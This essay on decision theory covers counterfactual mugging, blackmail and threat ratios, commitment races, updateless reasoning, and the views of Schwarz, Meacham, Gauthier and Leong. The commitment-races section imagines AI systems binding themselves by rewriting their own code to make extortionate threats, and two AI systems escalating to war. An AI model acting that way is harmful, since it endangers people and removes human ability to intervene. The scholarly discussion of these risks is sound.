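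Scott Garrabrant's card game uses a fine of the same form but has no Omega. Alice is dealt a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she decides whether to show it if it is Low. Her opponent, who is in another room, then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has. The opponent loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High, so the opponent does best by giving an honest estimate. They play only once, and the opponent is very good at working out what Alice would do.

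When Alice hides her card, the opponent sets p to 1 if she is someone who shows Low cards, and to one half if she hides every card.

| Alice's policy | Loss with High | Loss with Low | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show Low cards | $1.00 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Hide every card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Hiding a Low card costs Alice 25 cents, but the same policy saves her 75 cents when the card is High. LessWrong's page on *Counterfactual Mugging* states that she would be better off on average if she always showed the card, but by these figures she does better by hiding it.

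Garrabrant prefers this game to the usual mugging because someone facing Omega might suspect a trick. Here, the opponent wants only to minimise its own fine, which doesn't depend on how much Alice loses. The problem arises because Alice wants to keep High cards secret. Garrabrant applies the point to people who will neither confirm nor deny something. They may have no important secret now, but refuse in order to protect the secrets they would have on other occasions.

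Spite could change Alice's best policy, but only by changing what the opponent announces. Suppose the opponent values each dollar Alice loses as much as w dollars of its own. If she hides every card, the opponent's best announcement is no longer one half but:

p = 1 / (2 × (1 − w)), up to a maximum of 1

When w is 0.5, the opponent announces 1 for every hidden card, and Alice loses a dollar each time. Showing Low cards reduces her average loss to 50 cents, because the opponent would still pay a fine for calling a visible Low card High. Hiding remains the better policy only if w is below about 0.29. Ill will above that level reverses what Alice should do, even though each card is still equally likely.

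### What motives are evidence for

An agent approached by a real stranger will rarely know the rule the stranger follows, and may have to infer it from what the stranger seems to want. If the stranger wants money and is free to choose the coin, the agent should suspect that the coin favours tails. This suspicion is unnecessary if someone else controls the coin, as the court did for the heirs. A lack of greed does not show that the coin is fair, because a stranger with no interest in the result has little reason to check it.

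Motives also affect whether the stranger would have paid the prize. After tails, the stranger can easily claim that heads would have brought $10,000, so the agent should ask what would have made the stranger pay it. A greedy stranger might have paid because of a contract or to attract future customers. An insurer pays claims partly because it wants to sell more policies, so its desire for money makes it more reliable. A disinterested stranger has no reason to cheat but may also lack a strong reason to keep a promise.

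When the stranger makes a threat, the agent needs to know whether the stranger would also have threatened someone who would refuse to pay. A greedy stranger has a reason not to, as long as making that threat has some downside for the stranger. A stranger who enjoys the harm for its own sake is more likely to threaten people who would refuse, which can make paying the better policy. The agent may therefore have more reason to pay a cruel stranger than a greedy one.

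The agent can combine these possibilities in a single threat ratio. Suppose that, before any threat arrives, the agent expects to meet one threatener. It believes there is an 80% chance that this will be a greedy extortionist, who threatens every payer and no refusers, and a 20% chance that it will be a vandal, who threatens everyone. A payer is then certain to be threatened and a refuser has a 20% chance of being threatened, so the threat ratio is 0.2. The agent should refuse if the demand is more than a fifth of the harm, as it is in the virus case, and pay if the demand is smaller.

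An agent could decide case by case, refusing people who appear greedy and paying those who appear to be vandals. This works if the agent can tell them apart, but a greedy extortionist who can predict this policy has a reason to pose as a vandal, perhaps by boasting of attacks on people who never pay. If the pose is easy and convincing, the agent ends up paying everyone. Police records of attacks on known refusers are better evidence than boasts, because an extortionist could add to them only by carrying out attacks that lose money.

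## When a threat counts as already given

To use the threat ratio, an agent has to treat the threat as something that might not have happened. But by the time the agent decides whether to pay, it has already been threatened. In the LessWrong discussion about what "blackmail" means, Nesov asked why an agent in that position should care about the outcome in which nobody threatened it.

### Nesov's puzzle about the default

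People usually distinguish blackmail from trade by comparing the options on offer with a default, which is roughly what would happen if the other party did nothing. A blackmail victim must choose between two options, both worse than the default, while a customer is offered something better. Without a default, a threat looks like generosity, so in Nesov's example, someone who agrees not to blow up your car has given you a charitable gift.

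However, once the threat has arrived, being left alone is as counterfactual as any other event that didn't happen. Nesov compared being left alone to the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the god of a parody religion, giving you $1,000 and free internet access. You would prefer that to paying your internet provider, but this doesn't make the provider a blackmailer. If you know that neither being left alone nor the monster's gift has happened, it is unclear why you should compare your options with one and not the other.

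One reply was that the default is whatever takes no time, money or effort from the other party. Leaving your car alone is then a default, and so is not giving you food. But a person who loves blowing up cars might demand $10,000 to leave yours alone. Leaving it alone would mean giving up some pleasure, yet the demand is still blackmail.

Another participant appealed to Schelling points, outcomes that people expect of one another without discussing them. Strangers usually expect to be left alone, and they call it blackmail when someone threatens to leave them worse off than that. Sometimes people expect more. Someone who will pull a drowning child from a pond only for $1,000 seems to be a blackmailer, although the child would be no better off if that person had never walked past. This helps to explain how people use the word, but it doesn't tell a victim whether to pay. The same is true of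 a suggestion to define the default as what the other party would do if it didn't expect you to respond to incentives.

A more useful reply for the victim was that convincingly committing to refuse would have made the threat less likely, because the blackmailer would have had no reason to make it. The same policy would not have made the monster's gift more likely, since no commitment could have brought the monster into existence. Nor would a policy of never paying for internet access get you free access, because a provider gains nothing by serving people who don't pay.

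Nesov accepted that people reason this way, but he wanted to know what makes such reasoning correct. He answered briefly that an outcome can be impossible either because it contradicts the agent's observations or because the agent can prove that it can't occur. Being left alone is impossible only given what the agent has observed, so an agent that chooses its policy without relying on that observation can still consider that outcome.

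The reply about commitments also assumes that you could have committed before the blackmailer chose whom to threaten, but blackmailers can make commitments too. If this one had already resolved to threaten you no matter how you would respond, your commitment would have come too late to deter them.

### A game of commitments

The following game is invented, but its numbers come from the virus case. The researcher chooses between threatening everyone and threatening only predicted payers, and the victim chooses whether to be a payer or a refuser. All predictions are perfect. Each cell shows the victim's payoff and then the researcher's, in millions of dollars.

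| | Threaten everyone | Threaten only predicted payers |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim pays** | −100, +100 | −100, +100 |
| **Victim refuses** | −150, −150 | 0, 0 |

Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. If the blackmailer threatens everyone and the victim pays, the victim would lose another $50 million by refusing, and the blackmailer would gain nothing by sparing refusers. If the blackmailer threatens only payers and the victim refuses, the victim would lose $100 million by becoming a payer, and the blackmailer would lose $150 million by threatening a refuser.

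A victim who takes the rule "threaten everyone" as fixed faces a threat ratio of 1 and should pay, while one who takes "threaten only payers" as fixed faces a ratio of 0 and should refuse. Both calculations are correct, and the payoffs don't determine which rule the victim should take as fixed.

If the blackmailer's choice can't influence the victim's, threatening only payers is never worse for the blackmailer, and it is much better if the victim refuses. A blackmailer with any doubt about the victim should then threaten only payers, which favours refusal. But if the victim learns the rule before settling on a policy, a blackmailer who has committed to threatening everyone collects $100 million. If the victim commits first to refusing and the blackmailer learns of it, the victim loses nothing. Each side therefore wants to commit before the other. If both commit without knowing what the other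 has done, the market crashes and each loses $150 million.

Committing to threaten everyone is a gamble, because some victims will refuse anyway. Success earns the blackmailer $100 million and failure costs $150 million, so compared with leaving a refuser alone, the commitment is worthwhile only if the chance that the victim gives in is above 60%. Committing to threaten just over two thirds of refusers is still enough to make paying the better policy, and it lowers the required chance to slightly more than 50%. The blackmailer can therefore set the threat ratio that the agent has to estimate.

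The coin in *Counterfactual Mugging* can't commit to a rule the way a blackmailer can. An agent that chooses its policy after seeing tails still keeps its $100. Agents that choose late don't make tails more common, but they do give blackmailers a reason to commit to threats early.

The blackmailer also has to make the commitment believable. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture given in 1959, analyses a similar game in which the victim complies or resists and the threatener then accepts that choice or punishes it. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat. Threateners can overcome this doubt by binding themselves irrevocably or by putting up something they would forfeit if they backed down. They can also leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg's example of a threatener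 who really was irrational is Hitler.

The researcher has solved Ellsberg's problem, because the virus can activate without any further decision by the researcher. But this only guarantees that harm will follow a refusal once the virus is in place. It doesn't commit the researcher to deploying the virus against agents who would refuse, and in Soares and Fallenstein's version the researcher is too risk-averse to do so. A blackmailer needs both commitments in order to extract money from an agent that would refuse a selective blackmailer.

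### The baron and the countess

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* uses a model he credits to Yudkowsky to show how a blackmailer can gain from having his rule taken as fixed. A baron and a countess have had an affair. The countess can pay the baron 10 units of utility. After seeing whether she does, he can reveal the affair, which would make each of them lose 100 units. The baron has four tactics.

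| Baron's tactic | Countess's best response | Baron's payoff | Countess's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Keep silent whatever she does | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | +10 | −10 |

The baron evaluates each tactic by assuming the countess will know he has adopted it. Only the last tactic earns him anything, so he chooses it. Because she pays, he never has to carry out the threat, so it doesn't matter how much doing so would hurt him. Armstrong notes that he could add a promise to burn down his own palace.

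Although the baron acts last, he chooses his tactic as if he were going first. Armstrong reports that Yudkowsky calls this position a "superior epistemic vantage". The countess treats the baron's tactic as a fact she can't influence, and the baron knows this. Two agents can't both have this advantage over each other, but a third person can have it over the baron. For example, the countess's brother, an archduke, might threaten to shoot the baron if he blackmails her, which would make silence the baron's best tactic.

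The model shows what follows if the countess accepts the baron's tactic as fixed, but it doesn't show that she should. In Armstrong's formal version, the baron's program reads her source code, and it compares tactics only if she would accept his behaviour as fixed. The program has no instructions for a countess who wouldn't. Armstrong acknowledges that both programs are incomplete and may run forever against other kinds of agents.

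Readers immediately asked what would stop the countess from having committed never to respond to blackmail. One answered that whoever commits first wins. If the baron has already committed, she can only make things worse by committing too, and if he knows that she committed first, he has no reason to threaten her. Another reader rejected the idea of going first, because an agent's source code already determines what it will do in every situation. On this view, "making" a commitment only means discovering or announcing what the agent was already going to do.

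Participants then tested this idea on the counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega tossed its coin a thousand years ago, before the agent had committed to anything. If the earliest commitment wins, the toss seems to count as a prior commitment to the demand, so the agent should accept the result and keep its $100. A participant who would pay replied that the date of the toss doesn't matter, because going first means getting the other party to learn of your commitment before they make their own. On this view, the baron wins only if hearing about his commitment persuades the countess to make an exception for him.

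A further comment proposed that the countess needs no earlier commitment at all. Whenever she wishes she had committed to refusing, she should simply refuse. This works against a baron who reads her code before committing, because he will see that committing to blackmail gains him nothing. But a baron could follow the same rule and carry on with his threat whenever he wished he had committed to it earlier. If both follow this rule and read each other's code, the rule doesn't determine who gives way.

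### Forecasts from an agent's original code

An agent could try to deter blackmailers by changing its own code. Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem shows why an agent that began with CDT might not do this even when it can. A researcher has a copy of the agent's original code and will deploy a virus only if confident of being paid. After the researcher obtains the copy but before they decide whether to deploy the virus, the agent can modify itself to refuse payment. The researcher knows this and has to predict whether the agent will do so.

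The agent would be safe if it were the kind that makes the modification. But a CDT agent reasons that its choice has no causal effect on the researcher's copy. If the copy would make the modification, the virus won't come, and the agent gains nothing by modifying itself. If the copy wouldn't, the virus is coming, and the modification would turn a $100 million loss into a $150 million one. So the agent doesn't modify itself, the researcher predicts this, and the virus arrives.

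The agent might even pay to stay vulnerable. If it is certain that the copy would decline the modification, it expects the virus and believes that being modified to refuse would cost it an extra $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to prevent the change. If it gave the copy only a 50% chance of declining, it would expect the change to cost $25 million on average and would pay any smaller amount to prevent it.

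A CDT agent would accept the same change before a blackmailer had any information about the agent, just as it would commit to paying Omega before the scan. That change doesn't protect the agent in Retro Blackmail, because the blackmailer uses the agent's original code, which the agent can't causally change no matter how early it acts.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that a version of CDT that chooses policies instead of acts refuses ordinary counterfactual blackmail but still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it treats the copy's behaviour as independent of its own. To resist, the agent has to regard its choice and the copy's choice as outputs of the same algorithm. It then sees that if it makes the modification, the copy does too, and the researcher stays away.

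An agent can treat a threat as given because it chooses its policy too late, or because it overlooks something that varies with its policy. In Retro Blackmail, where the researcher threatens only predicted payers, the CDT agent acts as if the threat ratio were 1 when it is really 0. Recognising the link with the copy, however, doesn't tell the agent what to do about a blackmailer who has committed to threatening everyone.

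### Commitment races

If the side that commits first wins, both sides have an incentive to hurry. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents as both bullies and cowards if they choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they care enough about their reputations. He compares their situation to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, unless both do so at once and crash.

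For Kokotajlo, "first" refers to the order in which each agent learns about the other, not to clock time. Each agent gives in to whatever commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. An agent that studies its opponent carefully before settling its own policy can therefore end up in the countess's position, even if it decided years before the opponent acted. This pressures agents to commit before they have thought much about each other.

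Updateless agents don't avoid the race. In Kokotajlo's view, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and an agent may do this too early. He imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely, but use slightly different formulas for a fair division. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they end up at war. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it.

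He isn't certain that the problem is serious, and considers the objection that people rarely carry out devastating threats today. He replies that AI systems could make commitments by altering their own code, and that these would be harder to break and easier to verify than human promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that commitments meant to build trust can also support extortion. Ransomware, for example, works better if the attacker can credibly promise to restore the data after payment. A threat may also be more credible when no human can intervene, which gives the person making it a reason to hand control to an AI system, even though the system might act on a false alarm.

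A more optimistic post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that an artificial superintelligence could protect itself by committing before it simulated the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim was that the proposed solution could keep a slight conflict between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster. The commitment game suggests why ignorance of the other side isn't a full defence. A victim who hasn't looked at the blackmailer can't be intimidated, but if the blackmailer hasn't looked at the victim either, they may both lose $150 million.

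Another approach is to make commitments binding only after a delay. Each side could then withdraw its commitment after seeing the other's, although the rules for withdrawing might cause a new race. Researchers were still working in 2026 on safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that make everyone better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, a trading program might come to care about a worthless file as much as its money, so that a blackmailer could threaten the file instead of the market. If the program refused, only the file would be lost, but if it bargained as before, it would still have to decide whether to pay $100 million.

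### Choosing where to start

An updateless agent needs a starting set of beliefs from which to compare policies. In the virus case, different starting beliefs lead to different threat ratios. Suppose the blackmailer has committed to threatening everyone, but would have spared refusers if they had foreseen that this agent would refuse despite such a commitment.

| Where the agent starts | Threat ratio | Better policy |
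|---|---|---|
| After the virus is in place | 1 | Pay |
| After the blackmailer commits, before the virus | 1 | Pay |
| Before the blackmailer commits | 0 | Refuse |

An agent that starts after the commitment treats an engineered threat as fixed, even if it is updateless about the virus. If the agent starts earlier, its choice should depend on how likely the blackmailer was to make the same commitment anyway. If that chance is 30%, the threat ratio is 0.3 and the agent should refuse. If it is above two thirds, the agent should pay. A blackmailer who would threaten everyone however victims respond counts as exogenous for this purpose.

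The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a predictor who writes to a homeowner once a year and asks for $1,000. Before writing, she leaves the house alone if she predicts payment and gives it termites if she predicts refusal. She writes to everyone equally often. Paying looks better here than in the ordinary termite problem, but Carlsmith notes that people may also want to deter such behaviour. To remove this complication, he suggests supposing that she simply enjoys putting people in strange situations and will continue whatever they do. That makes her rule exogenous by stipulation, though a real victim would have to find out whether the supposition was true.

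One of Armstrong's readers tried to build this distinction into a policy. The countess would give in only to agents who would blackmail her even if she were certain to refuse, and only if nobody had made them that way to exploit her exception. She needs the second condition because a greedy baron could build a machine that threatens everyone. If the countess starts after he builds it, the machine is exogenous and she pays, but if she starts before, he might not have built it for someone who would refuse. A blackmailer could also build such a machine before the victim exists, and the victim's designers would then face the same choice between paying and refusing.

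A story from the online debate tests how far back an agent should go when evaluating its choices. An emperor sets his bear on prisoners he predicts will run, because he enjoys the chase, and frees those he predicts will stand still. His predictions are right 99% of the time. Once the bear is set loose, a prisoner who runs has a 25% chance of escaping, while one who stands still has none. Before the emperor decides, a prisoner who would run has about a 74% chance of dying, and one who would stand still has a 1% chance.

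Once the cage is open, running seems the only sensible choice. Someone argued that the problem starts at this point, so the outcome in which the bear stays in its cage is no longer relevant. Someone else replied that although the cage opens before the prisoner acts, whether it opens still depends on what the prisoner would do. Another participant warned that if agents always accepted such facts as settled, others could work out which facts they would accept and arrange them to their own advantage. This is a good reason to adopt a policy of standing still, but the rare prisoner whom the emperor misjudges gives up a 25% chance of survival by following it.

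Starting earlier protects against this kind of manipulation, but Carlsmith doubts that there is a clear place to stop. An agent that goes back to childhood might choose a policy based on a religion it has since rejected. If it goes back to before birth, it is unclear whether it should know even basic logic. One could instead imagine a child with an adult's knowledge, but someone would still have to decide which facts to include. For a mugging that uses a digit of pi, the agent has to start from beliefs that include Omega's offer but not the digit, and it may never have actually held those beliefs.

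Even with a starting point, it can be hard to work out what policy follows. Carlsmith discusses Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues someone stranded in the desert only after predicting that the person will pay on reaching the city. From an earlier position, the best policy may be to pay, or it may be to refuse the ride, so that one's younger self would have a reason not to take foolish trips into the desert. These problems don't lead Carlsmith to reject updateless policies, but he says he doesn't know how to choose the position from which to evaluate them.

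In the virus case, a poor starting belief can be expensive. Suppose an agent starts out believing that blackmailers threaten refusers only 10% as often as payers, and commits to refusing. If the true ratio is 90%, a refuser loses $135 million on average for every $100 million that a payer loses. Police records of attacks on refusers could help correct this error, but the agent would have to decide in advance how to interpret them. If it always treats them as evidence of an exogenous danger, a blackmailer may find it worthwhile to attack a few refusers at a loss to make later victims pay.

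## Theories that give other pairs of verdicts

A CDT agent judges its options only by what they can still change, so it doesn't have to choose a starting point in the past. It keeps its $100 after tails and pays the researcher once the virus is in place. Some people would refuse both demands because they think an agent can resist blackmail without giving Omega $100 for a prize it already knows it won't receive.

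### Refusing the mugger and paying the blackmailer

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that a blackmailer knows of an indiscretion that would ruin you and will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He thinks you should obviously pay and calls the advice to refuse "insane". The usual defence of refusing is that people who refuse rarely attract blackmailers. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who has already been approached by a blackmailer and can no longer choose to avoid it.

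He rules out two easy replies. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so a person who would refuse can still end up in this position. You are also certain that you will never face anything similar again, so a refusal can't deter later blackmailers.

The threshold c/L determines how reliable the blackmailer must be for the theories to disagree. If paying costs $1 and ruin costs $1 million, an updateless agent refuses only if the threat ratio is below one in a million. If the blackmailer threatened refusers a thousandth as often as payers, a refuser would lose $1,000 on average for every $1 that a payer loses, so the updateless agent would pay, as Schwarz would. If the blackmailer recognised payers and refusers equally well, refusing would be the better policy only if he were right more than about 99.9999% of the time.

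Making the ruin worse makes a refusal look crazier, but it also lowers the threshold. Whenever refusing is the better policy, a refuser loses less than $1 on average for each threat that a payer would receive, however bad the ruin. Schwarz accurately describes someone who loses everything to save $1, and his opponents accurately describe a policy that costs less than $1 on average. With stakes this unequal, the theories disagree only about near-perfect predictors. They disagree over a wider range when the stakes are closer together, and in the virus case they disagree at every threat ratio below two thirds.

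Defenders of refusing also argue that refusers do better than CDT agents. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents are compared. Among agents who face the blackmailer's demand, those who pay do far better. Refusers do better only if the comparison includes agents whom the blackmailer left alone. In the comments on his essay, Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents often do better on average if they follow functional decision theory. But he prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. By this test, CDT does better in both the mugging and blackmail. But the test assumes that a problem's origin doesn't matter, which someone who refuses blackmail denies.

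Schwarz thinks we can get the benefits of refusing without giving up CDT. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather let the blackmailer harm them both than submit, so a blackmailer who can predict this has no reason to threaten it. In the virus case, its pride would have to outweigh the $50 million it would save by paying. But pride doesn't vary with the threat ratio. If the blackmailer threatens everyone, the proud agent still refuses, and loses $150 million instead of $100 million. Pride also gives it no reason to pay Omega. To do that, it would need some other preference, such as a strong dislike of backing out of bets it would have accepted.

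In another of Schwarz's examples, Procreation, following functional decision theory makes an agent's life worse. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably never have existed. He values even a miserable existence, so according to the theory he should have a child. One can reject this conclusion and still refuse blackmail, because the conclusion follows only if the father's decision is treated as varying with the son's, whereas a blackmailer forecasts the victim's own response. Schwarz allows that, in comparing how agents fare, it makes sense to count the effects of their own dispositions.

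### Acts, policies and the ability to commit

Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about paying the $1 from neutral premises. Both can agree on how much worse off refusing leaves the victim once the threat has arrived, and on how well refusers do on average. They disagree about whether rationality belongs to single acts or to policies.

We judge an act by comparing paying with refusing in the situation the agent is in, but when we judge a policy we also count the situations it prevents. Schwarz points out that functional decision theory sometimes evaluates an act by considering only scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it. Against a perfect blackmailer, for example, the value of refusing comes entirely from a scenario in which the blackmailer makes no demand. This is a strange way to assess an act, but it is normal for a policy, because a policy of refusing can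 be valuable even if the agent never has to carry it out.

Before any forecast, a CDT agent would bind itself, if it could, to pay Omega and refuse the researcher. Later it does the opposite, and this conflict is a problem for the view that only acts matter. Defenders of this view can answer that the agent was unlucky, not irrational, because it had no way to bind itself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines a general form of this answer, which he finds in the work of Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne.

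In an example from Arntzenius and his co-authors, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. Each piece is worth eating whatever she does with the others, but she loses her place in Eden if she accepts infinitely many. Under the standard theories, she takes every piece and ends up nine units of utility worse off than if she had taken none. If she could bind herself to stop, the same theories would allow it. They conclude that the ability to bind oneself is very useful, but that Eve's disaster doesn't count against the theories.

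Meacham rejects this excuse. A problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem with more options, so a good result there doesn't make up for a bad one here. He would accept the excuse if every theory led to disaster without binding, but some don't. His example is cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do. It ranks complete strategies by their value at the outset:

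Value of a strategy = Σ P₀(w given the strategy) × U₀(w)

Here w stands for a way the world might be, and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. "Given" can have an evidential or a causal sense. In the evidential sense, the agent pays Omega and refuses the researcher, as long as its initial probabilities don't already include the result of the toss. In the causal sense, the verdicts also depend on when the predictor makes the forecast. If the predictor studies the agent once the agent exists, the agent's initial strategy can affect the forecast, and the verdicts are the same as in the evidential sense. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent existed, no strategy could affect it, so the agent keeps the $100 and pays the $100 million.

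Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial beliefs instead of its current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current beliefs, the question assumes the standard theory. His argument for cohesive decision theory is that it gives the intuitively correct prescriptions. That won't persuade Schwarz, who has the opposite intuition about the $1.

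A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a post by Abram Demski, takes the argument about commitment further. If someone offers an agent the chance today to become something that will pay Omega tomorrow, then under ordinary expected utility theory, it should accept. The commenter concludes that an AI wouldn't long keep a decision theory under which it refuses to pay, so studying such theories is a waste of time. Demski replied that an agent uncertain about mathematics may be unable to achieve this kind of consistency. The argument also applies only to future muggings, so it doesn't show that an agent that never had such an offer should pay after seeing tails.

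### Gauthier's test for commitments

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, makes room for commitments without going as far as Meacham. He judges an act by the way of deliberating that leads to it, and a way of deliberating by how well the agent's life goes as a result, including any opportunities it opens up. In one of his examples, a farmer needs help with his harvest next week, and his neighbour will need help a week later. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning the favour. If he will decide whether to help only by the consequences, his neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, and both are worse off.

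Gauthier thinks the farmer can sincerely promise to help and should keep his word, because he does better by getting help and returning it than by making no promise. But on Gauthier's view, honouring a promise is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than having made none. MacIntosh (2022) puts this condition in terms of intentions, saying it is never rational to act on one if you expect this to leave your life worse than if you had never formed it. The promise to help with the harvest meets the condition, and so does an intention to drink a toxin that will make you ill for a day, if a donor pays you $1 million for sincerely forming that intention the night before.

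A promise to pay Omega fails because, after tails, keeping it leaves the agent $100 worse off than if it had promised nothing. The agent should therefore refuse to pay, and since it can foresee this, it can't sincerely promise to pay. An agent that made no promise also refuses, because it has no promise to keep.

This result fits badly with Gauthier's reason for proposing the test. An agent that expects to meet Omega would gain $4,950 on average from a way of deliberating that let it pay. Gauthier acknowledges that no account can ensure that someone who acts on their reasons can always expect the best life, because people deliberate at different times. Later in the essay, he introduces more complex intentions, which he calls policies, so the verdict applies only to his test for single commitments.

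A commitment to refuse blackmail fails the test too. Gauthier describes two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. One proposes to stop contributing, and the other threatens to let the lane decay, which would hurt both. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves the second farmer worse off than if he had made no threat and maintained the lane alone. A trading program that resolves to let the market crash is in the same position. If the researcher deploys the virus anyway, keeping the resolution costs $150 million, while an agent that had made no resolution would have paid $100 million, so by Gauthier's test the program should pay.

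Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb so that he can enslave the other, who becomes disposed to ignore threats so that he can stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit reports that Gauthier earlier accepted that ignoring even this threat would be rational, but later changed his view. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, the victim should hand over the coconut if death is worse than the slavery he would have suffered without the disposition.

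### Refusing both

Gauthier's farmer benefits from his promise in the life he actually leads, while an agent that pays Omega does not. Demski makes a similar distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. He calls a problem all-upside if updateless reasoning gives the agent a higher expected value in the situation where it is deciding. In a mixed-upside problem, the gains go to other possible selves, whom the agent no longer believes in. LessWrong's page on *Counterfactual Mugging* classifies the mugging as mixed-upside, unlike Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker.

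Demski adds that the gain in a mixed-upside problem depends entirely on the agent's prior. In the comments, he considers giving Omega $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world that the agent always thought extremely unlikely. The exchange is worthwhile only if the agent's prior made that world more than about 1/100,000 as likely as the actual one. Two agents with different priors could disagree about this even after learning the same facts.

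Refusing a perfect predictor's blackmail seems to have no downside, because the researcher leaves refusers alone and so nobody suffers the consequences of refusing. An agent that pays Omega after tails, however, loses $100. So one can consistently accept the case for refusing blackmail and reject the case for paying Omega.

One commenter objected that the gains go to different possible selves in both types of problem. The commenter thought the real difference was that the agent in the mugging still exists whatever it does, while in an all-upside problem a different choice can remove the world the agent is in. Demski agreed and added that all-upside choices rule out possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement. This description fits blackmail well, since a policy of refusing rules out the world with the virus.

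The distinction is less clear when predictors make mistakes. Suppose the researcher threatens every payer and one refuser in ten. Out of 100 refusers, the researcher leaves 90 alone, and each of them saves the $100 million it would have lost as a payer. The other ten each lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Each of those ten gives up $50 million for the sake of possible selves who weren't threatened, though it already knows that it isn't one of them, just as an agent that has seen tails in counterfactual mugging knows that it won't get the prize.

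An agent that refuses Omega because other possible selves don't count should therefore pay a fallible blackmailer, however rare the mistakes are. If the researcher threatens only one refuser in a million, this costs the researcher an average of $150 per refuser, but the agent will pay $100 million because a refuser in its position would lose even more. The agent would have refused an infallible researcher and lost nothing. A rule that lets a blackmailer gain so much from an occasional mistake is hard to defend.

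### Why pay at all?

In 2019, Chris Leong asked LessWrong's readers why anyone should pay Omega. He accepted that someone who refuses would have missed the prize on heads, but he didn't see why that mattered after tails. He also doubted the argument that one would have committed to paying. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as if it had committed to taking one box was effectively committed all along, and gets the million. But in the mugging, an agent that has seen tails can act as if it had made no commitment and keep its $100.

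Demski answered that people thinking about how to make decisions are partly choosing how they will decide in future. If an agent now thinks that it should pay in later muggings, it has a reason to avoid ways of reasoning that would reverse this. Leong agreed about future muggings, but was asking about someone who has never considered the matter and faces one mugging already under way. He also made the demand harder to accept by supposing that Omega would have saved your life on heads and now asks to cut off your hand.

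Four days after posting the question, Leong proposed the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and rewards agents who would have paid if it had landed the other way. The table shows why an agent can't ignore the outcome it hasn't seen.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
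| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |

Refusing on heads leaves an agent $100 better off on heads, whatever it would do on tails, and the same is true with the sides reversed. An agent that treats what it would do on the other side as fixed therefore refuses and gets nothing, however the coin lands.

Leong uses this to argue against the principle that an agent should consider only branches consistent with what it has observed. An agent that follows the principle does worse even in its own branch, so it can't defend the principle by saying that it cares only about that branch.

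A critic objected that this doesn't extend to the original mugging. In Leong's dilemma, an agent's choice on heads is strongly correlated with what it would have done on tails, so if it pays, it can expect to receive $10,000 itself. This is the same selfish reason an agent has to take one box in Newcomb's problem. In the original mugging, paying after tails helps only the self that saw heads. Leong agreed that someone could pay in his dilemma and still refuse in the mugging.

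He suggested weakening the correlation by having Omega ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that an agent couldn't assume it would make the same choice on both sides. But both sums are tiny compared with the prize, and it is unclear why an agent would pay one and not the other. Even if the change works, it shows only that an agent should compare policies. In Leong's dilemma, always paying beats never paying however the coin lands. The dilemma therefore doesn't show how to weigh a loss on one side against a gain on the other, as the mugging requires.

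In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), Leong lowers the demand to $1 and replaces the prize with a punishment. Omega does $1 million of damage to an agent if it predicts that the agent would have refused had the coin landed the other way. A commenter objected that the original offered a bribe but this version is extortion, and that paying extortionists encourages them. Leong replied by assuming that nobody will ever know, that the agent can't discourage Omega, and that Omega will never do anything similar again.

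The essential assumption is that the agent can't discourage Omega from playing, because even if the game is secret and happens once, Omega could choose to play only with people it expects to pay.

In the discussion of the original dilemma, someone suggested a compromise between caring only about one's own branch and giving every branch its full weight. An agent could give a reduced weight, w, to branches it knows it isn't in. After tails, it would then pay Omega if w × $10,000 is more than $100, which means that w must be above 1%. If a blackmailer threatens every payer, the agent should refuse when:

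w × (1 − r) × c > r × (L − c)

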